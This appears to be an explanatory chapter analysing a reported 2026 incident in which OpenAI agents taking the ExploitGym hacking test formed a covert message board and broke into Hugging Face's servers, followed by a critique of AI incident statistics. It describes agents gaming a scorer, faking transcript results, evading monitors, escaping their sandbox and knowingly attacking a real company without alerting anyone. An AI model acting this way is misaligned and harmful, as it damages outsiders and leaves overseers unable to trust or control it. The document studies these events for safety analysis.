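GPT-6 Astra's attacks stayed inside a simulation, but in July 2026 other OpenAI agents that were also taking a hacking test broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Some commentators described the agents as a secret civilisation that had taken over part of OpenAI, while others said a program had merely done its job. The two main sources are a technical report by OpenAI and an investigation by METR, the independent evaluation organisation, with help from a researcher at Redwood Research. Both came out on 26 August.

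### What happened

The test was ExploitGym, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. In each one, an agent receives software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to reach the flag. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions made clear that agents should use only the specified flaw and would fail if they did anything else. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards against hacking. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software from an internal package store that they all shared.

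Many of the tasks were impossible. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into in the intended way, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task worked out that it could leave notes for other agents in the package store. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

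On 10 July one of the agents found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The main attack began the next day, and about 700 agents took part. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

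About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own models on 20 July.

Whether 700 attackers seems like few or many depends on which agents they are compared with. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If the total was 20,000, the attackers were 3.5% of them. But few agents ever found the message board, and of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

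The impossible tasks strongly influenced which agents reached the board. Unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one (93/198 divided by 7/700).

### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI (2026) said in its first account, on 21 July, that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get test solutions and were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". That sounds like cheating on a test, which is what Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, had expected to find.

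METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags and could produce the correct flag for any task. They didn't simply submit the flags, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They therefore needed to make a forged success look genuine, and many agents attacked Hugging Face hoping to find out how the scorer worked.

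As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents were therefore trying to fool a check that did not exist, and they could have received full marks without attacking anybody.

METR used an AI system to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, based on their transcripts. It classified about 60 as mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The difference almost disappeared when it counted every motive an agent expressed, with 97 agents looking for something connected with the scorer and 89 looking for solutions or records. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely, and agents that joined in that hour may not be typical.

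OpenAI's first account was therefore more incomplete than false, because the agents did take private test material from Hugging Face, including an archive from a closely related benchmark. But five weeks later, OpenAI's technical report still described the agents as looking for solutions online and gave the scorer much less attention than METR did.

The difference matters because a stolen answer key spoils one test, while an agent that learns to fake the evidence of how it worked could mislead whoever checks its work on any task. At least 20% of the agents in METR's sample showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. About 7% succeeded in small trials, making the transcript show a false result for a command. METR found no agent that had faked a whole solution this way, though it could not rule out tampering too good to detect.

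OpenAI's report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. METR says that the transcripts OpenAI gave it contained false results. Both statements can be true only if the graders and monitors use a different record from those transcripts. Anyone relying on OpenAI's reassurance would want to know whether they do.

METR's report also has weaknesses. Its three investigators had six days on site, and the transcripts were so long that they left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made mistakes, and METR warns that they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, which may have made its account too charitable. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could also redact non-public information,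 although METR says the report notes any redaction that removed something important to its conclusions.

### "Rogue" agents and secret civilisations

The day after OpenAI's announcement, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributed the claim that the models "went rogue" to OpenAI. The company's post describes an "unprecedented cyber incident" and does not use the word "rogue". Fatimah also quotes a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which refers to a "significant security incident". "Rogue" was the journalist's summary, but readers would have taken it as the company's own admission.

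The word "rogue" fits if it means only that the agents acted outside their limits without anyone directing them. But people also speak of a rogue elephant or a rogue state, where the word suggests something dangerous that has escaped all control. These agents were still trying to pass OpenAI's test. The headline "OpenAI agents hacked startup to cheat on test" would have been as short and much clearer.

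The details published in August led to a more dramatic version of the story. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes a summary from the Dwarkesh Podcast, according to which "three consecutive secret AI civilizations" had arisen at OpenAI. In that account, each was wiped out and the next emerged from its remains, until the third took over part of the company while people remained "more or less in the dark".

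Much of this has some basis. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May. OpenAI wiped the package store on 6 July, and new message boards appeared two days later. The agents using them divided up the work, set rules for shared equipment and began signing important messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another. On 19 July, agents gained administrator-level control of some of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

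The word "secret" is partly wrong, because an internal team at OpenAI saw message-board activity around late May and security staff came across it again in June. The story of a civilisation rising from its ashes also suggests one continuous group with a memory and a plan, but METR found that the agent behind the main July board did not know about another board set up a few hours earlier. According to OpenAI, the research model had been in training while agents were using the earlier boards, so what survived the wipe was probably a learned habit. There is one real case of inheritance, in which the agents of 19 July found and used keys and code that earlier agents had left behind.

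"Conspiracy" is the most misleading word in the podcast's summary because it implies a plot against people. The messages METR studied were overwhelmingly about getting past a scorer.

### Prompt loops and bad engineering

Some coverage played the intrusion down just as early. On 29 July Fortune (2026) ran a section headed "The AI didn’t know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". The section drew on Hugging Face's own analysis and quoted an employee, Adrien Carreira, as saying that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". Carreira's remark holds up fairly well, since METR describes an agent that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines but decided not to. The heading does not hold up, because METR found that agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside their task, and one stated that the user had authorised only the target server and not Hugging Face's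 infrastructure.

Newport's case is more careful. He describes an agent as an ordinary program running in a loop. The program sends a language model a description of the situation, prompts it for the next step, carries out that step, adds the result to the description and repeats. He argues that after thousands of rounds the system is likely to end up with a garbled version of its original goal, as in a game of telephone. He concludes that nothing in the system has rebelled, and that companies should stop running such loops unsupervised with powerful tools.

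Newport first explained the "swarm" in the same way, as one loop handing parts of its job to smaller loops. Readers objected that these agents had separate tasks and were supposed to be isolated from one another. On 1 September he added a correction acknowledging that OpenAI had been running many hundreds of independent loops. He also noted that others had pointed to the model's training in cooperation, which made the messages between the loops less surprising.

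His description of the loop is accurate, but it doesn't settle what the loop was doing. One could describe a chess program as a loop that scores moves and picks the best, and the program would still be trying to win. The image of a garbled message also fits the evidence poorly. The agents did depart from the task OpenAI had set, but hundreds of them departed in much the same direction and kept going for days. As one of Newport's readers replied, this looks more like a calculated plan than a strange tangent.

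In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Techdirt, 2026), Glyn Moody objects mainly to the word "rogue", which he calls an unhelpful anthropomorphism that is good for clickbait and hides important issues. He still takes the incident seriously. His article reports METR's findings at length, and the second half of its headline is about researchers calling for AI development to slow down. People who share only the first half may give the impression that he thinks the incident was trivial.

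Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, blames the attack on a lack of engineering practice. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, points out that the same acts would have been felonies if a human had committed them. These positions are compatible, because Khlaaf is explaining what allowed the attack to happen and Aguirre is describing how serious it was.

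Much of the remaining disagreement comes from four short arguments, each of which starts from something true or nearly true.

### "It served its assigned task, so it was aligned"

People who make this argument sometimes compare the agents to the computer in the 1983 film *WarGames*, which nearly starts a nuclear war because it is trying to win a game. On this view, the software pursued the objective it was given, and whoever set that objective is at fault.

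The premise that the agents were serving their task is false, because they were pursuing a passing score. The task was to break into a program by using a particular flaw, and the instructions ruled out other methods. Doing a task as instructed usually earns a passing score, but when a task was impossible, the agents still pursued the score.

Some agents tested ways of cheating by running experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs and could help only the other agents. One wrote that sacrificing its run would help the team but forfeit its own chance of passing, then decided that this chance was "already near zero". Another reasoned that it should "obey collective". No one at OpenAI had assigned these agents to help the others cheat.

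OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Even if the agents had been serving those goals, they would not have been aligned, because developers also have intentions about how a task is done.

The comparison with *WarGames* is useful for understanding training, because OpenAI found that it had mistakenly rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the page had no control for doing so. The agent took over more of the machine than it was supposed to have, changed the time that way and was rewarded for this too. This kind of probing beyond set limits became more common over at least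 one of the training runs that produced the research model. So the agents in the intrusion may well have been doing what training had rewarded, which would explain the misalignment but would not show that there was none.

The computer in the film cannot tell the game from a real war, whereas several of OpenAI's agents wrote that Hugging Face was real and off limits. In Anthropic's four incidents, the evidence never quite established that a model had recognised it was harming outsiders without permission and carried on, but the evidence here comes much closer. One agent acknowledged that attacking external infrastructure was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

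METR checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this kind of understanding, and a chain of thought can be wrong about a model's reasons. But these statements are admissions, so they are harder to dismiss as convenient excuses than Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated. The agents' behaviour is also evidence of this understanding, because they would have had little reason to hide how they got the flag unless they had registered the rule against getting it by other means.

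### "The safeguards were off, so only people were at fault"

People chose to run the agents without safeguards. As in UK AISI's tests, the missing filters explain why nothing stopped the attack, but not why the agents attempted it. Blaming the attack on that choice alone wrongly assumes that any agent without safeguards will attack outsiders, whatever its own tendencies are.

An agent that does only the hacking it was assigned is safe for outsiders even without such filters. Hundreds of agents joined the attack, but one agent on the board recognised it as malicious under the same conditions and decided to stay out.

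Some of OpenAI's other evidence supports this argument. After the incident, the company built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. That rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. If that result holds up, OpenAI could have prevented much of the behaviour by setting up the original evaluation differently. But the figures are OpenAI's own, some are preliminary, and the company has good reason to want its system to do well.

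The word "only" is therefore the mistake. The phrase "at fault" is also ambiguous, because it can mean either causing the harm or deserving blame for it. The model's learned tendencies were among the causes, but it doesn't follow that the model deserves any blame.

### "It isn't conscious, so it had no aim"

This argument fails because a system can have an aim without being conscious. Like the agent in the coin experiment, OpenAI's agents kept steering towards the same outcome when circumstances changed.

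The agents could not exploit their targets in the intended way, so they found another way to get the flag. They believed the scorer would reject a flag obtained this way, so they tried replacing the target with an easier one, tampering with the logs and interfering with the grading. When agents lost one route to the internet, they looked for others.

Newport has two good reasons to distrust the quotations that made these agents famous. A chain of thought may not reflect why a model acted. Models also imitate science fiction about AI, as they did on Moltbook, and are more likely to do so when a prompt reminds them that they are AI systems. A line such as "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" is therefore very poor evidence that an agent felt excited.

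Neither reason counts against an aim inferred from actions, as a commenter on Newport's article pointed out. Suppose the agents wanted a pass and believed that the scorer would examine their methods. Then, without that belief, they would not have done many of the things they did. One could test this prediction by telling agents at the start that the scorer looks only at the flag. If they submitted the flag and stopped, that would confirm the prediction. If they still attacked outsiders, they must have had some other aim or habit.

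This test may never be run on the research model. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the model, and METR could not question or re-run it. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available, but it accounted for only about one in twenty of the agents.

### "It broke out, so it was hostile to people"

A system may break out of confinement to get something outside, whereas this argument assumes that it has something against the people who confined it. OpenAI's agents appear to have wanted access to the internet for information about their tasks, and to Hugging Face for information about the scorer. The agent that coordinated much of the cheating also hoped that Hugging Face's servers might be connected to the test. It seems to have lost interest in the attack when other agents found no connection.

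The agents also sometimes behaved in ways that hostile agents would not have. One agent found that it could send email from a compromised account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It posted the idea on the message board, and another agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. It is strange that the second agent objected to this after finding the stolen credentials, but its veto is hard to reconcile with malice.

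METR found that agents often reasoned about evading automated security checks but rarely about deceiving humans. The clearest exceptions were misleading labels on malicious code that agents submitted to Hugging Face. That finding covers only July, and METR's AI readers may have missed worse cases. Moody describes another incident, in which OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board. In May, for unknown reasons, they began editing under the name of one of its administrators, in one case by replacing a letter in the name with a nearly identical Cyrillic one.

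The agents weren't hostile, but Hugging Face still lost private data to them. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a human to what was going on, and none did so. One said that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Such indifference can do as much damage as hostility, and people who fear a machine uprising may overlook it because it doesn't look like one.

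### What OpenAI knew beforehand

Finding the causes of the attack does not settle who is to blame, which depends on who could have been expected to act differently, given what they knew. An AI agent can be a cause, and retraining it may be a sensible remedy, but it can't pay compensation or answer for a decision. For blame, the important evidence is about OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the charge in its title, and OpenAI's own timeline supports it:

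- **Late May.** Agents in training used the package store to get onto the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access.
- **27 June.** A security alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were using the store as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **4 and 5 July.** The agents' activity knocked the store offline. Investigators found that its security had failed at administrator level.
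- **7 July.** After fixing the weaknesses it had found and starting a fresh copy of the store, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. The new message boards appeared the next day.

In OpenAI's defence, the agents got onto the internet in July through a different, previously unknown flaw. The company had also closed the earlier route and reported it to the store's manufacturer. It says the significance of the message board was not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

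This is a reasonable defence against the charge that OpenAI did nothing, but a weak one against the charge that it was careless. By 5 July OpenAI had good evidence that its agents would look for holes in the store and use them. It closed the holes it knew about, which did nothing about that tendency, and then gave tens of thousands of agents access to a fresh copy of the same software. UK AISI's staff, whose own agents went wrong later that month, had also had some warning, but of cheating on tests, whereas OpenAI had seen agents take over the system through which they later escaped. Khlaaf's criticism seems well founded here, and "negligent" seems a fair description on the published evidence.

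One reader of Newport's article went further and suspected that OpenAI had guessed what would happen, tested it, and then presented the result as a surprise. There is no evidence for this. The impossible tasks are a known problem with ExploitGym, and Hugging Face's servers would have been a reckless place to stage a demonstration. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" by OpenAI. He was speaking about the company, so his remark does not settle what the agents were trying to do, though it could easily be quoted as if it did.

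### Whether "rogue" lets the company off

Newport suspects that AI companies benefit from the dramatic version of events. In his view, OpenAI wants people to see such incidents as the inevitable result of AI becoming more powerful, and to see the company as the technology's reluctant steward. Blaming the AI would also spare the company from explaining why it ran the test the way it did.

This is only partly right as a claim about OpenAI's choice of words, since "rogue" came from the press. But a company can also shift attention away from itself in calmer language. OpenAI's technical report calls the incident "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events" and says that its lessons extend to the entire industry. The claim about the industry is reasonable, given what happened at Anthropic and UK AISI. But calling the incident an outlier fits badly with the timeline,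 since agents had been doing related things for two months.

The choice of subject in a sentence can also affect whom readers blame. "The models circumvented controls" and "OpenAI resumed the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over the store" are both accurate. The models' actions were what was new about the event, so a report has to describe them, but a report that described nothing else would leave readers with nobody to blame.

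An experiment could test whether the word "rogue" changes whom people blame. Researchers could give two groups the same account of the intrusion, except that one version would say the models "went rogue" and the other that they "broke the rules of a test". They should ask each group separately how much blame OpenAI and the models deserve, because people might blame the models more without blaming the company any less. The word could even count against OpenAI by suggesting that the company couldn't control its models.

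### Crimes, lawsuits and California's AB 316

Newport goes further than Aguirre, who says that the acts would be felonies if a human had committed them. Newport writes that OpenAI built a system "which committed a felony." Aguirre's claim is safer, because laws against computer intrusion generally require somebody to have gained access knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant its agents to enter Hugging Face. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible, and it was unclear when OpenAI came forward whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint.

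In a civil case, a company can owe compensation for harm it never intended. A California law known as AB 316, in force since January 2026, limits the use of "rogue" behaviour as an excuse. If a plaintiff claims that an AI system caused harm and sues somebody who developed, modified or used it, the defendant may not argue, as a defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 does not make companies liable for whatever their systems do. The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case, and defendants keep their other defences. They can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether others share the fault. Newport wants "stringent liability standards" for systems of this kind. AB 316 is much weaker than the most demanding standard, strict liability, under which a company pays for the damage even if it took every reasonable precaution.

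If Hugging Face sued OpenAI under this law, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that its agents had acted on their own, even though they had. It could argue that nobody could have foreseen an attack through an unknown flaw, or that people who left their Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet were partly responsible. The strength of the first argument would depend largely on what OpenAI's staff had seen in May, June and early July.

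## Counting cases to support a general claim

The Hugging Face intrusion shows that AI agents can attack a company without anyone telling them to. "AI has begun acting against people" is a much broader claim. "Has begun" implies that such acts were once absent or rare and no longer are, and "AI" implies AI systems in general, not one research model in one badly contained test. Ten more reports of similar incidents would not establish either point.

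A count of cases could support a general claim if it met three conditions. Its definition of a case has to stay the same throughout. It needs a denominator, the number of occasions on which the act could have happened. And the people counting have to know how they found their cases, because searching harder turns up more cases even if the act hasn't become more common.

A general claim could be about the number of attacks or the rate of attacks per job. If agents do ten times as many jobs next year but attack somebody half as often per job, there will be five times as many attacks, even though each job is safer.

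### The MIT tracker's categories

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms and near-harms, built from reports that people submit and editors review. It had reached 1,600 incidents by November 2026, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify these incidents. Its causal taxonomy has three parts. "Entity" is the main cause, which can be an AI system, a human or something else. "Intent" is whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal. "Timing" is whether the event came before or after the AI was deployed for use by end users.

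In the latest figures from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, about half of the incidents are intentional and only 2% happened before deployment. The largest group involves malicious actors, mostly committing fraud or manipulating particular people. For a smaller set of 988 incidents, the AI Incident Database gives full counts:

| Part of the taxonomy | Counts |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 699 (71%), human 281 (28%), other 8 (1%) |
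| Intent | unintentional 560 (57%), intentional 416 (42%), other 12 (1%) |
| Timing | after deployment 958 (97%), before 22 (2%), other 8 (1%) |

The 71% is the share of incidents in which the taxonomy names AI as the cause, which it does whenever the harm arises from a system's decisions or actions. One of its examples is generating harmful content, and a chatbot that gets a fact wrong would qualify. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often AI acted on its own initiative. Counting only the incidents also labelled "intentional" doesn't help much, because the definition's example is an AI that somebody deliberately programmed to deceive.

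A separate list of risk types contains a closer match, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The database doesn't show a count for this type, but its group has 261 incidents, of which 253 are cases of systems lacking capability or robustness. If each incident has only one type, at most eight of the 988 incidents can involve an AI pursuing its own goals.

That figure probably doesn't cover the intrusions of 2026. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tracker already listed 1,366 incidents in March of that year, so the set of 988 is likely older. The attack on Hugging Face came mostly from an unreleased model, so its timing label would put it in the small group of events before deployment. Anyone who filtered the data for deployed products could miss it.

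The tracker's trend seems to contradict the general claim. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of incidents that were intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and so did the share attributed to humans. But AI's share of incidents can fall while the number it causes rises. If AI caused 70 of 100 incidents in one year and 120 of 300 in a later one, its share would fall from 70% to 40% even though it caused 71% more incidents. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents, and a large increase in deepfakes lowers the share of other kinds of incidents.

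The labels are also uncertain. The pages with the charts state that the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and that an article on this is coming. But the tracker's home page states that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation study.

### 179 incidents of "misaligned" AI

A different definition can produce a much more alarming total. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) started with 1,256 incidents from the same database. A language model identified 286 that had happened at work, and the researchers had survey data on the task involved in 214 of these. They concluded that misaligned AI had caused 179 of the 214, or about 83%.

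The researchers call a system "misaligned" if its traits differed from those that workers would have preferred. They asked 202 workers what AI should be like when it does tasks the workers know well, such as whether it should be imaginative or practical. A language model then judged from news reports whether the system had shown the opposite trait, and whether the incident could still have happened without it. If a lawyer wanted a practical system and it invented court rulings, it would be misaligned in this sense, but by the definitions used in this reference it has probably just made an error.

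This definition is reasonable for people who design office software, and the paper states it clearly. But a reader who had learned the word "misaligned" from the Hugging Face case would take "83% of workplace AI incidents come from misaligned AI" to mean something very different. The percentage also depends on which total is used, since the 179 incidents are 63% of those at work but 14% of the 1,256.

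None of these percentages measures how often a system went against its developers' intentions. The researchers also surveyed 197 developers and attribute 74% of the mismatches to developers, because developers preferred the trait that caused the trouble. In those cases the system may have been what its developers wanted, which is nearly the opposite of misalignment as this reference uses the word.

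### What agreement between coders can show

*Whose Risks Count?* covers many more incidents, 9,001 from three databases. Its codebook has one label for misuse, defined as any use outside the intended purpose, and another for whether the misuser was the deployer, a user or a third party. The paper reports no totals for either label, so readers can't tell from it how many incidents were misuse in that broad sense.

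It does report a narrower category for people who deliberately use AI to harm, but the category's share depends heavily on which incidents one counts. Malicious use makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents, and failures of system safety 13%. The researchers then kept the 1,901 incidents that they could compare with company filings to the US securities regulator from both before and after the event. Among these, malicious use falls to 8% and safety failures rise to 30%. The main reason is that 1,706 of the 3,828 malicious incidents had no named provider or deployer, so the researchers had no company filings to check. A journalist could therefore write that misuse is over three times as common as safety failure, based on the full set, or almost the reverse, based on the matched set.

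The incidents were labelled by one of Anthropic's Claude models. On a sample of 100, its agreement with a human coder was 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders sort 100 incidents by whether an AI pursued a goal of its own. Each says yes to ten, and they give the same answer on 90. They would agree on 82% by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. Both said yes to only five of the fifteen incidents that either of them picked out.

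A kappa of 0.92 shows strong agreement, but it covers all the labels together, and the paper gives no separate figure for misuse. A sample of 100 also provides little evidence about rare categories. If one incident in a hundred involves an AI pursuing its own goals, the sample will contain about one such case.

Coders also seem to find causes harder to judge than harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, tested agreement on 150 of them. Before the coders discussed their answers, agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed. Strict rules can make coders' answers more consistent without making them correct. For example, the codebook for *Whose Risks Count?* assigns an agent that deletes files to lack of capability or robustness, so coders would classify the Replit case that way without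 looking at the logs.

Coders can agree perfectly and still be wrong if their source is wrong. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry dated 1 September, describes the Claude intrusions as a malfunction caused by misconfigured tests. Eight days later, Anthropic published its finding that the models had been misaligned. Coders working from the entry would all have agreed on an explanation that Anthropic was about to revise.

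### Six runs in 141,006

Unlike incident databases, Anthropic's search for intrusions has a denominator. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems, a rate of 0.004%, or one run in 23,500.

In August, Anthropic found a seventh run among transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts followed and found no other case as serious. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, so the apparent rate fell by a factor of almost 3,000 even though the number of known intrusions had risen. The rate fell because the new total included many tests unrelated to hacking, as well as training exercises and the logs of helper agents.

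To estimate how often Claude attacks outsiders when it has the opportunity and a reason, we should count only the runs in which it had both, and neither total does this. We learn little about that rate from a run in which the model quickly finds the flag by the intended route. If, hypothetically, only 300 of the 141,006 runs combined an open connection with a target the model couldn't reach, the six runs would be 2% of them. Anthropic hasn't published the real number. The six runs also aren't independent, since Claude attacked the same company in four of them.

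The numerator, the number of cases found, depends on how well the search worked. In the wider search, an automated first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but one that catches only half of such cases would still find all four one time in sixteen. One AI monitor had already accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing real was at stake, so another AI reviewer might also miss a case.

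At the other extreme, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of its runs at UK AISI. That is roughly 5,000 times the rate in Anthropic's first search, but the two figures don't conflict because they cover different things. UK AISI's figure is for one model in one permissive test, and it includes actions that fell short of a break-in. Anthropic's pools different models and exercises, many of which may have given the model no reason to look outside the exercise.

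Neither figure estimates the risk in ordinary use. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use because most customers don't ask Claude to attack anything and the released models have safeguards that these tests lacked. That judgement is sensible, but the search didn't measure it. Customers also connect agents to real accounts and leave them to work among real people, which most tests avoid.

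To estimate the rate of attacks in ordinary use, researchers would need a very large random sample of sessions. If reviewers check *n* sessions and find no attack, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, since a higher rate would produce at least one attack more than 95% of the time. Finding no attacks in a million sessions would still be compatible with a rate of three per million. At that rate, agents running 10 million sessions a day would carry out about 30 attacks a day.

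### How cases come to light

Most collections of incidents have no denominator, and their contents depend on how the events became public. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) shows this by sorting 487 records of events involving AI agents according to how each one surfaced. Those records remained after duplicates were merged in a set of 602 candidates.

| How the event surfaced | Records | Records with actual harm |
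|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw disclosed by researchers or vendors | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 38% of the records involve actual harm. If researchers published another hundred harmless demonstrations, that share would drop to 31% without any agent becoming safer.

The same problem affects a comparison that seems to give strong evidence that autonomy is dangerous. Among records in which a generative AI system acted, actual harm occurred in 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents and 8% of those involving agents that need a person's approval. But the approval group contains only two records from the classes in which harm is common, compared with 33 in the autonomous group. Autonomy may well be dangerous, but we can't conclude that from these figures, as Kumar and colleagues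 point out.

The 92 safety failures are the most relevant to whether AI has acted against people, because no attacker triggered them. However, they include both accidents and misalignment. It is also sometimes unclear whether the agent acted at all. Of the 380 records that the registry attributes to an agent's action, 65 carry a flag marking that judgement as debatable.

Kumar and colleagues compare their registry to NASA's collection of voluntary aviation safety reports. NASA warns that its reports can't show how often something happens in total or establish a stable trend, but people who quote AI incident databases are often less careful about these limits.

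Voluntary disclosure distorts dates as well as totals. The Claude intrusions took place from January 2026 onwards, but all of them became public between July and September, because OpenAI's announcement had prompted Anthropic to look. Two of the victims didn't notice anything until Anthropic contacted them. A chart arranged by date of disclosure would show a sudden rise in incidents that summer, partly because companies had started searching. The chart would also make a developer that never searched look better than one that searched and published what it found.

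Media coverage also affects which cases get counted. *Whose Risks Count?* warns that incident databases depend on it, and so miss unreported events and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Companies' official filings rarely fill the gap. Of the 1,901 matched incidents, only 33 (1.7%) appeared in a report by the company itself.

Some studies collect cases from users instead, as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, did in 2026 for a study of scheming. User reports can reveal behaviour that researchers did not think to test for. They are poor evidence of a trend, because the number of reports depends on how many people use agents and how likely those people are to post about a strange result, as well as how often agents misbehave. If three times as many people use agents and each is twice as likely to post, there will be six times as many reports even if the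 agents behave as before. A posted screenshot may also leave out what the user had asked for, which was the problem with Moltbook.

### What would support a trend

The number of harmful acts by agents has probably risen, simply because there are more agents and they can do more. Whether they misbehave more often per job is much less clear, especially as the newest Claude models did better than Mythos 5 in tests. A sound claim that the rate is rising would need a study along these lines:

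1. The researchers fix the definition in advance, for example "an agent knowingly accessed an outsider's system without permission and nobody had directed it to". They also fix how serious an act must be to count.
2. They draw random samples of ordinary agent sessions from each period, and publish how many sessions they checked and what the agents had access to.
3. They search every period with the same tools and the same effort. They plant some known cases in the samples to measure how many the search misses.
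4. They date each case by when it happened.
5. At least two coders classify the cases without knowing the date or the model, and the researchers report agreement for the label that the claim depends on.

The study would also need enough cases. Suppose it finds two attacks in one year and five in the next, in samples of equal size. Even if the true rate hadn't changed, there would be a 23% chance that at least five of the seven attacks fell in the second year. With 20 attacks and then 60, the equivalent chance would be well under one in 10,000 if the attacks were independent. They might not be if many agents attempted the same faulty task, as in Anthropic's four runs against the same company.

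A real rise in the rate would still need an explanation. The models might have become more reckless, or people might have started giving them harder jobs and wider access. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by running each new model on the same tasks, with the same permissions, and checking whether the rate still rises. They would have to keep the tasks secret and realistic so that the models don't recognise them as tests.
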